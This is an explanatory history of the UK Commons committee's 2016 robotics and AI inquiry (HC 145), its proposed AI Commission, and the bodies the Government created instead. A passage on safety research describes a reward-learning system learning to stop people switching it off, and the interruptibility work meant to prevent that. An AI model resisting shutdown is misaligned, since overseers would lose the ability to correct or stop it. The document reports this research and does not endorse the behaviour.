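# The 2016 House of Commons inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence and the AI commission it proposed

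## Why did MPs investigate AI in 2016, and what did they hear?

In October 2016 the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (HC 145). The MPs thought it was too early to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as a sector. Instead, they asked the Government to set up a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, to develop principles for the technology and advise ministers. No body with that name and design was ever created. The inquiry lasted almost seven months and covered jobs, ethics, law, weapons and research funding.

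The Science and Technology Committee ("the Committee") was a select committee, a cross-party group that examines some part of the Government's work. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, departmental committees in the Commons have up to 11 members, choose their own lines of inquiry, take written and oral evidence and report to the House. The Government then usually has 60 days to reply. Committees cannot make law, and ministers don't have to follow their recommendations. Caygill, surveying research on committee influence, cites a 1993 study by Hawes in which the government accepted 60 per cent of committees' recommendations on environmental policy. Caygill also notes that governments sometimes accept a recommendation and then fail to carry it out.

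### How the inquiry began

The inquiry grew out of an "evidence check", in which the Committee asked the Government for short statements of the evidence behind particular policies. It put these statements online for anyone to criticise, as its chair Nicola Blackwood explained in Utility Week's *public invited to scrutinise smart meter policy*. The Government could not produce the statement on AI, and the Committee gives that failure as its reason for deciding to look at robotics and AI.

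A Committee press notice on the whole exercise, which WiredGov published as *Government not clear on smart meter benefits* (2016), may explain why. The Committee had asked about nine policy areas, and ministers supplied nothing on two of them because nobody could identify a lead department. The Committee did not name the two, but AI was presumably one of them. If so, the problem was more basic than thin evidence, because no department was responsible for AI.

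The Committee was also concerned about timing, observing that policymakers tend to examine a new technology too late to have much effect on it. During the inquiry, the Government announced a Modern Transport Bill to promote driverless vehicles, and the White House held its own workshops on AI.

The inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The Committee invited submissions on four subjects: the effect on jobs and skills, whether the UK was exploiting the technology's benefits, the state of research and funding, and the social, legal and ethical issues. It received 67 submissions.

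Twelve witnesses then appeared over two days, 24 May and 28 June. The transcripts are the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May and its *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June. The May witnesses were the roboticist Rob Buckingham, the computer scientists Stephen Muggleton and Nick Jennings, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK, Richard Moyes of Article 36 (which campaigns on weapons), and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The June witnesses were Rose Luckin, who studies AI in education, Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte, the Oxford machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, Paul Mason of the public funding agency Innovate UK, Dave Coplin of Microsoft, and Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB. No minister appeared, and the Government gave its evidence in writing.

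Between the hearings, on 6 June, Blackwood and two colleagues visited Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and questioned two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. Blackwood gave up the chair on 19 July for a government post, as her eventual successor, Stephen Metcalfe, recalled in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2017). Tania Mathias became interim chair. On 13 September five of the Committee's ten members, including Mathias, agreed all 99 paragraphs of the report, which came out on 12 October.

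### What the Committee understood by AI

In March 2016, the month the inquiry opened, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. The Committee called the result a watershed, but stressed that AlphaGo could only play Go and that the abilities of AI systems were "narrow and specific". It found no agreed definition of AI and borrowed a loose one from a submission, which described AI as statistical tools and algorithms that combine into software specialising in a single task. Much of the recent progress came from machine learning, in which an algorithm uses large amounts of example data to find a statistical rule that links inputs to the right outputs. Everyday uses included voice recognition and spam filters. Most robots did not use AI, but the Committee expected that to change, so it examined the two subjects together.

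General AI, meaning a machine with roughly the range of human intelligence, did not exist, and the witnesses disagreed about how worrying it was. Jennings told the Committee that it was "an extremely long way away". When the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked what he called the "Terminator" question, whether AI might get out of control, Jennings answered that it would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime.

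Later the same day, Cotton-Barratt said that in several surveys of AI researchers, the average expert saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work in a field may be optimistic about it, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders. The Committee left these dates out of HC 145. It quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and otherwise wrote only that people were still debating whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive.

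### The evidence on jobs

HC 145 cites an estimate by Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Benedikt Frey, published by Deloitte in 2014, that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation over the following 10 to 20 years. The Bank of England had done similar research and estimated that up to 15 million jobs were at risk. Because the methods were similar, the second figure isn't much of an independent check on the first.

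Knowles-Cutler, whose firm had collaborated on the 35% estimate, told the Committee that the researchers had calculated it "purely from a technology point of view". They had not allowed for social and political resistance, the difficulty of installing the technology, or the possibility that human labour would stay cheaper. The figure is therefore an estimate of what machines might become able to do rather than a forecast of how many people will lose their jobs.

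He also told MPs that Deloitte had studied 360 types of job over 15 years and concluded that technology destroyed about 800,000 UK jobs and helped to create 3.5 million, which paid on average £10,000 more. Osborne did not think this over-optimistic, but he doubted that the next new jobs would pay as well. A truck driver displaced by an autonomous vehicle, for example, might find service work at a much lower wage. In Deloitte's own model, jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than jobs paying £100,000 or more. Its written evidence put 59% of wholesale and retail jobs at high risk, and 74% of those in transport and storage.

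Another reason Osborne thought the past was a poor guide was that algorithms were starting to do the cognitive work of paralegals and accountants, which made it harder to say what work would remain for people. A machine could also replace workers without doing everything they did. He pointed out that word processors had replaced typing pools even though they couldn't make coffee or small talk.

Other witnesses disliked the framing. Coplin complained of a conversation that was "all about humans versus machines" and preferred to talk about what people could achieve with better tools. Jennings expected AI to assist professionals more than replace them. Stringer asked why none of this investment appeared in the national productivity figures. Knowles-Cutler's best answer was that firms put off buying the technology where labour is plentiful and cheap. That explains slow adoption, but it also suggests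 that an estimate of what is technically possible can be far ahead of what firms actually do.

Ten years later, in July 2026, Frey told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that AI had so far had little effect on the labour market, except in a few areas such as translation and coding (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The 2014 estimate covers the period to 2034, so his evidence doesn't refute it, though it supports Deloitte's caveat.

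The Committee did not endorse any of the forecasts. It did find agreement that people would need to keep learning new skills, but Luckin said that schools concentrated on routine cognitive skills, which are the easiest to automate.

### The evidence on safety, ethics and law

Verification means checking that a system does what its designers intended. Jennings told the Committee that engineers willing to pay for the tools can prove that conventional software will do certain things and never do others. Nobody knew how to do this in general for systems that keep learning after release. Osborne said in June that his field had pursued slightly better performance on well-defined problems and left interpreting its algorithms for later. He singled out deep learning, the technique behind many recent successes, as hard to interpret. Blackwood asked Coplin where Microsoft stood on the problem, and Coplin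 said he was not familiar with the specifics.

Cotton-Barratt extended the question to systems much more capable than those of 2016. When such systems are too powerful for people to monitor everything they do, he said, their actions still need to match human interests. Researchers call this value alignment, and they were still drawing up research agendas for it. Reasonable people disagreed about how hard it would be, and he did not think the Government should assume it would be easy. He would have called such research premature for most technologies, because they are easier to study once built, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme. He advised legislators not to settle the long-term questions yet, but to write near-term rules that would still work if the systems improved radically.

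In HC 145, the Committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on transparency, on privacy and on Britain's lead in this kind of research, but not on alignment. It also devoted a paragraph to two pieces of safety research from June 2016. A project by DeepMind and Oxford academics dealt with interruptible systems. A system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent people from switching it off if being switched off reduces its reward. The researchers wanted a system that human overseers could interrupt repeatedly without teaching it to resist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, discussed how to engineer systems that operate safely and reliably. The Committee cited that paper again in its note of the DeepMind visit when discussing "safe exploration", the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without allowing it to make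 a disastrous error.

The Committee cited both items as examples of progress on verification, although Cotton-Barratt had told it that far too few people were working on the underlying problem.

AlphaGo was also an example of the problem of transparency. The program won one game with a move so strange that commentators took it for a malfunction, and it could not explain the choice. Although this hardly matters in Go, it matters a good deal if a similar system recommends a medical treatment, and several witnesses wanted algorithms that people could inspect. Cotton-Barratt asked who should be able to understand them, since a system might be intelligible to its programmers, its users or the public, and in more or less detail. Luckin pointed out that some AI systems for teaching could already show how they had reached their decisions. A forthcoming European data protection law would give people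 a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, but after the vote to leave the European Union the Committee could not tell whether that right would apply in Britain.

The evidence on bias was more concrete. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and researchers from the University of Nottingham explained that any system trained on data can pick up the prejudices in that data. The Committee also questioned Coplin at length about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because users had taught it to repeat offensive remarks. Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether none of Microsoft's clever people had seen this coming. Coplin admitted the company had been naive and said he would run the experiment again with filters. The exchange illustrates the verification problem better than most of what the Committee printed, but Tay does not appear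 in HC 145.

Privacy came up because newspapers had just reported DeepMind's access to NHS patients' records. The Committee learned on its visit that the kidney-injury app at the centre of the story did not use AI. Cotton-Barratt thought AI would make the privacy problem worse, since it can extract more about a person from the same amount of data. The Committee pointed to the Council of Data Ethics, which it had recommended in an earlier report and which the Government was then setting up within the Turing Institute.

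The discussion of liability was mostly about driverless cars. The Law Society warned that if the question were left to the courts, judges would develop the common law only after something had gone wrong. After the hearings, the Government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover a car that is driving itself, while leaving the courts to decide who was at fault under existing law.

On weapons that choose their own targets, the Government's position was that its weapons would always be under human control and that existing humanitarian law was enough. Moyes told the Committee that "human control" could mean very different things. A commander might pick out one object to strike, name a type of object within a small area, or release a weapon programmed with many target types to roam widely for a long time. In the last case, the commander can no longer predict where it will strike.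 The law also asks commanders to judge whether each attack is proportionate, and they have little basis for doing so when a single "attack" is spread over several towns. Moyes wanted new international rules to settle what human control requires. The Committee set out both positions but made no recommendation on weapons or on liability.

### What the Committee recommended

When the report was published, Mathias said in a press notice that Government leadership in robotics and AI "has been lacking" (WiredGov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). This criticism recurs throughout the recommendations, which fall into three groups.

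The first concerned skills. The Government had still not published the Digital Strategy it had promised for January 2016. The Committee wanted it published without delay, along with an education and training system flexible enough for people to retrain throughout their lives. It had some reason for impatience, because the business department's first submission had listed the experts, academies and public bodies discussing the effects of AI on the economy and employment, but had not included the Government itself.

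The Committee judged that it was too soon to regulate the whole sector, but it wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once and proposed the standing Commission for that purpose.

The last group dealt with robotics and autonomous systems (RAS), the Government's term for robots and for systems that can adapt to situations nobody programmed them for. Ministers had named RAS one of "Eight Great Technologies" in 2013 and agreed in March 2015 to create a RAS Leadership Council. Buckingham told the Committee, "It did not happen". Asked why, the Government replied that "things have moved on" and mentioned meetings of senior officials and a lead official in the business department. British factories also had far fewer robots than their competitors. Wilson put the UK at about 31 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, against about 160 in Germany. Research looked stronger, but an official advisory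 council had calculated in 2015 that 80% of RAS research funding came from the European Union, which the UK had voted to leave five days before the second hearing.

The Committee asked for the Leadership Council to be set up at once, with members from industry, universities and the Government. The council would help write a Government-backed national RAS strategy, since the existing 2014 strategy was written by a group of academics and industrialists and had no official status. The Committee wanted the new strategy to set out how much the Government would spend, and to include a national RAS institute or a "Catapult", one of the centres where Innovate UK brings companies and researchers together to turn research into products.

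## What was the proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence meant to do?

The Committee discussed how to govern AI in paragraphs 59 to 74 of HC 145, and the proposed Commission appears only in the last two. The Committee first noted that some uses of AI, such as driverless cars and computers that help to predict cancer, had already arrived, even if larger effects were decades away. It expected the same legal and ethical questions to arise across fields. If so, a department that dealt only with transport or only with health could not settle them alone.

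### Why the Committee stopped short of regulation

Several witnesses wanted rules. Innovate UK described a "genuine request from researchers and industries" for legal and ethical governance that they could plan around. Wilson of ABB complained that standards and legal frameworks for robots were not keeping up with the technology.

Two witnesses compared AI with flying. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory thought people trusted airlines partly because the industry was highly regulated and investigated its accidents properly. Nelson of Research Councils UK made the same comparison in May. He expected that something like the Civil Aviation Authority would probably become necessary as the technology developed, but he did not ask for an AI regulator in 2016. HC 145 quotes him as wanting to ensure that "[AI systems]" are properly regulated, but the House of Commons Science and Technology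 Committee added the words in square brackets. In the Committee's transcript, Nelson was talking about driverless vehicles. He had offered them as an example after saying that any new technology probably needs standards and regulations, so the edit doesn't distort his view much.

Buckingham, also speaking about driverless cars, did not want "too much red tape around this at the wrong time". He preferred to test the cars openly in the UK and to regulate once people knew more about the problems. The technology trade association techUK warned that over-regulation at this stage could stifle innovation and cause the UK to lose its lead.

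The two camps agreed on the need for some governance and differed mainly over timing. techUK also called governance frameworks "vital", and Buckingham agreed that there should be standards, generally written by public bodies, for checking that AI systems work as intended. The Committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but said that careful examination of the ethical, legal and social questions had to begin at once. It also wanted the need for governance to be "continually assessed and acted upon", which meant that somebody would have to keep revisiting its 2016 judgement that it was too soon to regulate.

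DeepMind had an ethics board, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had begun an initiative on the ethical design of autonomous systems, and a committee of the European Parliament was examining the law on robotics. The Committee could not tell whether these groups were learning from one another. It quoted Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the innovation foundation Nesta, who said "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

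### The remit, the host and the members

In paragraph 73 the Committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI, including possible future developments. The Commission would focus on establishing principles for developing and applying AI, and on advising the Government "of any regulation required on limits to its progression".

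The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee did not explain that last phrase. On an ordinary reading, it means limits on how far AI itself may develop, which go well beyond rules on how people use it. At the Committee's hearing in May, Blackwood had asked Nelson whether there were areas where researchers should not develop AI because the disadvantages might outweigh the benefits. Nelson talked about ethical frameworks and air safety but named no such area. Since Cotton-Barratt had advised against settling the long-term questions yet, the Committee may have wanted a permanent body to keep the question under review until someone could answer it.

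The principles would presumably have covered the issues the Committee lists in paragraph 72: verification, transparent decisions, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. The Committee thought all of them needed continuous monitoring, which a one-off inquiry could not provide.

The Committee gave no reason for choosing the Alan Turing Institute as host. The most likely reason is that the Government was already setting up the Council of Data Ethics there. The choice raised a question about independence, because a research institute would be hosting the scrutiny of its own field. In a January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko similarly suggested that the Institute could facilitate a commission on the ethics of superintelligent AI.

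The Commission's members were to include lawyers, social scientists, philosophers, computer scientists, natural scientists, mathematicians and engineers, as well as people from industry, non-governmental organisations and the public. This list largely follows the evidence the Committee received. Coplin of Microsoft had wanted the technology industry, the Government, non-governmental organisations and consumers to discuss the issues together, and Cotton-Barratt's list included ministries. The Committee left the Government off its list, although it thought the Government's presence on the RAS Leadership Council crucial. It seems to have wanted the Commission to advise ministers from outside, but it never used the word "independent".

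The Commission would also have run a programme of public dialogue. Jennings wanted this to start early, because he thought dialogue about genetically modified plants had come too late. Some witnesses hoped it would build trust or correct misconceptions, while the Government also wanted to understand people's concerns. A few thought the public should help decide what the technology was for. Paul Doyle of Hereward College, which supports young disabled people, saw a "massive disconnect" between what university laboratories produced and what people needed at home. A group of 61 primary school children also sent in evidence. Their top priority for robots was helping disabled people to move and walk.

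Existing efforts were narrower than what the Committee asked for. Sciencewise, the national centre for public dialogue on science policy, had held a workshop called "RAS Policy and the Public" in March 2016, but its invitations went to policymakers, academics and industry leaders. The Committee did not say whether the public would help write the Commission's principles or only hear about them.

### Warnock's inquiry and Nesta's commission

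The Committee took the idea from two sources. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute had asked for a "Warnock-Style" commission in a joint submission. The campaign group Future Advocacy had made the same point.

They were referring to the philosopher Mary Warnock, who chaired an official inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research in the early 1980s. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had been born in 1978, when British law barely covered the technique. In 1984, Warnock's committee recommended a public authority to regulate treatment and research, and a ban on research on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament put both into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation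 and Embryology Authority, began work in 1991 and was the first of its kind in the world, according to The New World's *Critical Mass*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics attributes the Act's success and long life to the ethical foundations in Warnock's report, but says scientific advances are increasingly testing the Act's boundaries.

Jennings had recommended this example, both the inquiry and the authority that followed it, to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee as "a good model for something that works well". The 14-day rule is also the obvious precedent for a limit on a technology's "progression". But Warnock's inquiry dissolved once it had answered the questions put to it, leaving a statutory body to enforce the answers. Licensing suits fertility treatment because the clinics and laboratories are easy to identify, whereas the Committee expected AI to spread through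 one field after another. Even so, a House of Lords committee on AI also recommended the Warnock model, though "sadly it has not been followed", as Clement-Jones (2026) said in *Superintelligent AI*.

The other source was a proposal that Mulgan had presented in a talk at the Turing Institute in February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened. *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* called for a new public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" technological development. Mulgan argued that people would not trust the new technologies without such institutions, and that without trust the country would lose much of the public and economic benefit. He cited human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as fields that had earned trust, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had held back progress.

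Nesta later described the proposed body as one that would guide behaviour, norms and rules "with some formal powers of investigation and action". The Committee compared these powers to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a permanent advisory body that ministers had abolished in 2011. A commission like that could investigate and publish recommendations but not issue licences, so Mulgan was asking for less authority than the fertility regulator had, but much more than a discussion forum would have.

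The proposed Commission would be permanent, like Nesta's, and would start from ethical principles, like Warnock's. But the Committee did not ask for the powers to inspect and investigate that gave Nesta's model its force. Nor did it propose a statute or a regulator to follow the Commission's advice, which Parliament had provided after Warnock and which gave that model its force. It did not argue against these things either. It described both models in a single paragraph and then moved on to who should take part.

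### What the recommendation left open

The Committee set out the proposed Commission in two paragraphs totalling fewer than 150 words. It did not say whether an Act of Parliament should create the Commission. Without an Act, ministers or the host institute could have closed it at any time.

The Committee also did not mention any power to inspect systems or compel evidence. The inquiry's own example of bias was Google's photo app, which mislabelled people. To find out why, the Commission would have needed to see the training data, and it could have done so only if Google agreed. The Committee did not specify a budget, how members and a chair would be appointed, or a deadline for the Commission to start work or publish its principles. It also did not require the Government to reply to the Commission's advice.

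Select committees often leave such details to ministers, and the Committee may have done so deliberately here. But it was firmer in its recommendations on robotics, where it pressed for speed and a statement of funding. It outlined the proposed Commission so loosely that the Government could have claimed to satisfy it with almost any advisory group.

The boundary with the Council of Data Ethics was also unclear. The Committee had designed the Council to address the balance between privacy, anonymisation, security and public benefit, but the proposed Commission was also meant to cover privacy. Either body could have dealt with bias in a system that learns from data. The Committee said only that the Commission's work should be "closely coordinated" with the Council's.

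### Reactions in October and November 2016

The Committee's press notice, published by WiredGov, presented the proposed Commission as a way for the UK to provide "intellectual leadership". Industry could easily welcome that aim, and the Committee had also accepted techUK's warning about regulating too early. On the day the report was published, techUK's *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016) called it "a step in the right direction".

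The Royal Society's spokesperson (2016) neither supported nor opposed the proposed Commission, but pointed to a rapid review of data governance that the Society was conducting with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. The spokesperson hoped the review, which also covered machine learning, would help the Government design arrangements for both. While the review lasted, the two academies were doing some of the work of deciding what needed to be done, which had been "no-one's job". They had already brought academics, officials and businesses together at a seminar in July, recorded in the Royal Society's *Connecting debates on the governance of data and its uses* (2016).

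The Alan Turing Institute, the intended host, gave the warmest response. Its chief executive, Sir Alan Wilson, wrote to the Committee on 21 October, and the Committee published the letter on 3 November, according to Parliament's record of the letter (Alan Turing Institute, 2016). Wilson restated the recommendation almost word for word and said that if it went ahead, "we would very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation" of the Commission. Metcalfe, by then the Committee's chair, replied that he was pleased the institute was "ready to lead the standing Commission".

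Tech Monitor, which quoted both men, overstated the exchange when it called it a big step towards a UK ethics board and wrote that the institute had agreed to work with the Government. Wilson had written to a committee of MPs, which could not create or fund the Commission itself, and his offer depended on somebody else accepting the recommendation. Metcalfe's reply also went slightly further than the letter, since Wilson had offered to lead the Commission's creation, not to run it afterwards.

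### The assessment by Cath and colleagues

In a longer assessment, *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), Cath, Wachter and colleagues compared HC 145 with a White House report published on the same day and a draft report on robotics by the European Parliament's Legal Affairs committee. They found all three useful on particular problems but said none offered a long-term vision of the role AI should play in society. They called the proposed Commission an "excellent suggestion". All five listed the Turing Institute as an affiliation, so they were praising a plan to base a new body at their own institute. A footnote to this praise begins a disclosure but breaks off before its meaning is clear.

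They also described the plan as "completely original", but only its link with public debate was new. By their own account, the European draft proposed an Agency for Robotics and AI, made up of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. The agency would have recommended regulation, defined principles and run an EU-wide register of smart robots. On paper, it was stronger than the proposed Commission. The White House preferred to fit AI into existing regulatory schemes, such as those for cars and aircraft.

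Some of the criticisms are inconsistent with the text of HC 145. Cath and colleagues call the proposed Commission a "watchdog" and "independent", but neither word appears in the recommendation, and a watchdog would need powers that the Committee never requested. They say the Committee considered existing humanitarian law enough to govern autonomous weapons, but that was the Government's position, which the Committee quoted alongside Article 36's doubts. They also say the Committee made a concrete recommendation to take note of the European data protection law on automated decisions, when it had only described the law.

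Cath and colleagues' claim that free-market principles run through HC 145 is also weak. They treat the Committee's phrase "too soon" as support for light-touch regulation in general, but the Committee's reason was that the field was immature, and it repeatedly demanded more strategy, money and leadership from the Government. They are right that DeepMind was the only AI company the Committee visited, although it also questioned Microsoft and ABB in public.

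Their argument about the Council of Data Ethics is more convincing. They pointed out that a biased algorithm may have learned from biased data, and that an unbiased one may produce biased data that make another application unfair. Because hardware, software and data form a single system, two ethics bodies would divide a problem that needs one approach, even if they were "closely coordinated". They thought the two should probably merge, and proposed an independent international Council on AI and Data Ethics. They also warned that the proposed Commission would work only if the Government, industry and researchers relied on its advice. Paragraphs 73 and 74 would not have obliged any of them to do so.

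## How did the Government respond, and what was created instead?

According to the Committee's later account, the Government responded to the proposal for a Commission by saying that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already doing the work. The two academies then recommended a new body themselves. Between 2017 and 2023 the Government announced four bodies: the AI Council, the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the AI Safety Institute. It set up all of them without an Act of Parliament, and the first two no longer exist.

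### Before the formal reply

The Government's response began to take shape in autumn 2016, when its chief scientific adviser, Sir Mark Walport, set out his views in the Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence*, a note that grew out of a seminar at the British Academy that February. He listed other people's suggestions, including a code of conduct, an ombudsman and ethical review boards, and added that none was government policy. The Council of Data Ethics appeared only in a footnote. Walport praised the Warnock inquiry, as the Committee's witnesses had, but did not propose another. He expected the academies' study to offer "the clearest indication of the right way forward on ethics and governance". The digital minister, Matt Hancock, also welcomed the study in a foreword.

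Walport also thought it important to set out what needed doing before considering how to do it. That order is sensible, but Mulgan had complained that nobody was responsible for setting out what needed doing.

On 21 October, the day the Alan Turing Institute offered to lead the Commission's creation, Walport and Rothwell (2016), co-chairs of the Council for Science and Technology, advised the Prime Minister in *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence (RAAI)*. They treated the subject as industrial policy and did not discuss ethics or regulation. They argued that Britain had missed its chance with industrial robots but could still lead in the next wave if the Government picked a few national challenges, paid for places where firms could try out the machines, and trained more specialists. They also noted how little sound evidence there was about jobs and suggested that the Government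 commission some, although they thought ministers would need a policy before the evidence was conclusive.

Theresa May's reply, issued on 30 November, was mostly about skills (10 Downing Street, 2016). She credited the Committee with making the case for a government strategy and stressing science and mathematics education, but did not mention the Commission. She was answering a different group of advisers, so the omission proves little, though her reply does suggest which parts of HC 145 had caught Downing Street's attention.

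### The response of January 2017

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published the Government response on 16 January 2017, 96 days after its own report, compared with the usual allowance of 60 days.

According to the Committee's May 2018 report on algorithms, the Government responded to the proposal for a Commission by saying that "work on this front" was under way at the Royal Society and the British Academy. Ministers had in effect passed the question to the academies, and the Committee recorded neither a refusal nor a promise to decide later. But the academies were conducting a review that would end once it reported, whereas the Committee had asked for a permanent body.

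The next day, the review's co-chairs, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the Government's signal that it would draw on expertise to establish "the best principles and the soundest regulation" in a statement from the Royal Society (2017). Principles and advice on regulation were the proposed Commission's two main tasks. If Leyser and Richardson read the response correctly, ministers accepted that somebody should do this work but did not commit to a new institution for it. The co-chairs were hardly neutral, since the Government had just made their project the centre of its response.

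The Government was a little more forthcoming on robotics. Out-Law News' *New UK centre on robotics being considered* (2017) reported that the Government was considering a new RAS centre, which the Committee had requested.

### What the academies recommended

The academies published their review on 29 June 2017. According to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), they concluded that the rules and institutions governing data could not keep pace with the technology, and they wanted a new, independent body to oversee the whole framework. The British Academy's *Data management and use* describes the proposal as high-level principles to shape all forms of data governance, and a "stewardship body" to investigate new questions and find ways to anticipate the consequences of present decisions.

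The Government had responded to the Committee's request for a new body by pointing to a review, but that review also called for a new body, quite similar to the one the Committee had proposed. The main principle was that the use of data should promote human flourishing, and the academies wanted people to discuss the trade-offs openly and inclusively. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* records a seminar that October at which participants cited the fertility regulator as a success. They saw a need for a body to coordinate the existing regulators, and for rules on anonymised data, which data protection law does not cover.

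The academies' subject was data, though, and the Committee complained in 2018 that they "did not tackle algorithms more generally". The complaint seems fair, since a steward of data governance could deal with privacy and with bias from training data, but would have had no obvious reason to ask whether a learning system does what its designers intended or whether anyone should limit how far AI develops.

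### What became of the Council of Data Ethics

In its April 2016 reply, printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016), the Government agreed with the proposal for independent oversight and undertook to "consider how" to establish a Council for Data Science Ethics. It called the Turing Institute "well placed to play a leading role", but this was not a decision to put the Council there. HC 145 treated the Council of Data Ethics as forthcoming, which went further than the Government's promise.

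A year later there was still no Council. The Royal Statistical Society, which had suggested one to the Committee's big data inquiry, asked for it again in *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017). The Turing Institute had its own Data Ethics Group, led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a co-author of the assessment by Cath and colleagues, but the Committee had wanted a national council rather than a group within a research institute.

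The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, meanwhile planned an independent "Convention" on data ethics and AI with the Turing Institute, the two academies, techUK and others. This became the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. Unlike the Government's own bodies, the institute is independent of ministers, but they have no duty to respond to it.

### The AI Council and the Office for AI

The next proposal came in October 2017 from *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, a review the Government had commissioned from the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. It recommended creating an AI Council to coordinate the sector's development and making the Turing Institute the national institute for AI as well as data science.

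Ministers took up the first idea within weeks. In the Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017, they announced an "industry-led" AI Council, with a government Office for AI to support it. The two would champion research, encourage the use of data analytics and promote diversity in the AI workforce. The Committee had wanted a body to examine the consequences of AI rather than promote it.

The UK government's *AI Council* page describes the Council as a non-statutory committee of independent members who advised ministers. It last met on 21 June 2023. The government explained that the members' terms were ending and that the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted a wider group of expert advisers. It invited the former members to advise individually. This arrangement is weaker because individual advisers don't form a collective view as a committee can, and officials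 decide when to consult them.

The Office for AI was a unit of civil servants with no independence from ministers. In March 2023, it and the science department published a white paper with five principles for regulators: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. These overlap heavily with the issues the Committee had listed in paragraph 72. The Government did therefore produce a set of principles, more than six years after HC 145, but civil servants wrote them. The science department later absorbed the Office.

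### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The CDEI came closest to the proposed Commission. Ministers announced it in November 2017 with £9 million in funding. Its job was to review how the country governed data and AI and to advise on ethical, safe and innovative uses of both. Because it covered both subjects, it more or less followed Cath and colleagues' suggestion to merge the two proposed ethics bodies.

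The Government also intended the CDEI to last. BEIS's *Industrial Strategy Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018), a package of support from the business department and industry, said that an interim Centre would start work straight away and that the permanent one would have a statutory footing "in due course". By then Hancock was the secretary of state responsible. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's consultation, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, argued that businesses, citizens and the public sector needed clear rules and structures to innovate safely.

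In June 2018 ministers presented the CDEI, the Office for AI and the AI Council as a set of bodies that would deal with AI and data together, according to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018). Their roles were divided more clearly than those of the proposed Commission and the Council of Data Ethics. The AI Council would represent the sector, the Office would make policy, and the CDEI would advise on ethics and governance.

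The CDEI's first chair was Roger Taylor, who had founded a healthcare data business. SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* lists other founding board members, including Floridi, the retail data entrepreneur Edwina Dunn and Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. The group was fairly broad, though the Committee had also wanted members of the public.

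Parliament never passed the statute. The Record reported in 2023 that ministers seemed to have lost interest in an independent body with legal powers to scrutinise how the public sector uses algorithms. That September the department closed the CDEI's advisory board without a public announcement. It noted the closure on the board's web page, but in a way that sent no email to subscribers. A spokesperson quoted in Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board* said that the members had fixed terms and that the department was now drawing on a broader group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure". Ministers had given a similar explanation for ending the AI Council three months earlier.

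The CDEI's staff continued to work inside the department, which renamed the unit the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024, dropping the word "ethics". The unit no longer had a board, which had been the main feature distinguishing it from other teams of officials.

### The AI Security Institute and the change at the Turing Institute

By 2023 ministers were more interested in the risks from the most capable AI models, partly because of the attention that followed ChatGPT's release. They created a Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and announced its advisory board in the same month they closed the CDEI's. According to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the board's members included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

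The Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and researches ways to make them safer. It is part of the science department, so it has no formal independence from ministers. It began without statutory powers and relied on companies to voluntarily give it access to their models. But it has technical staff and can examine systems directly. Mulgan had thought this essential, though the Committee never asked for it.

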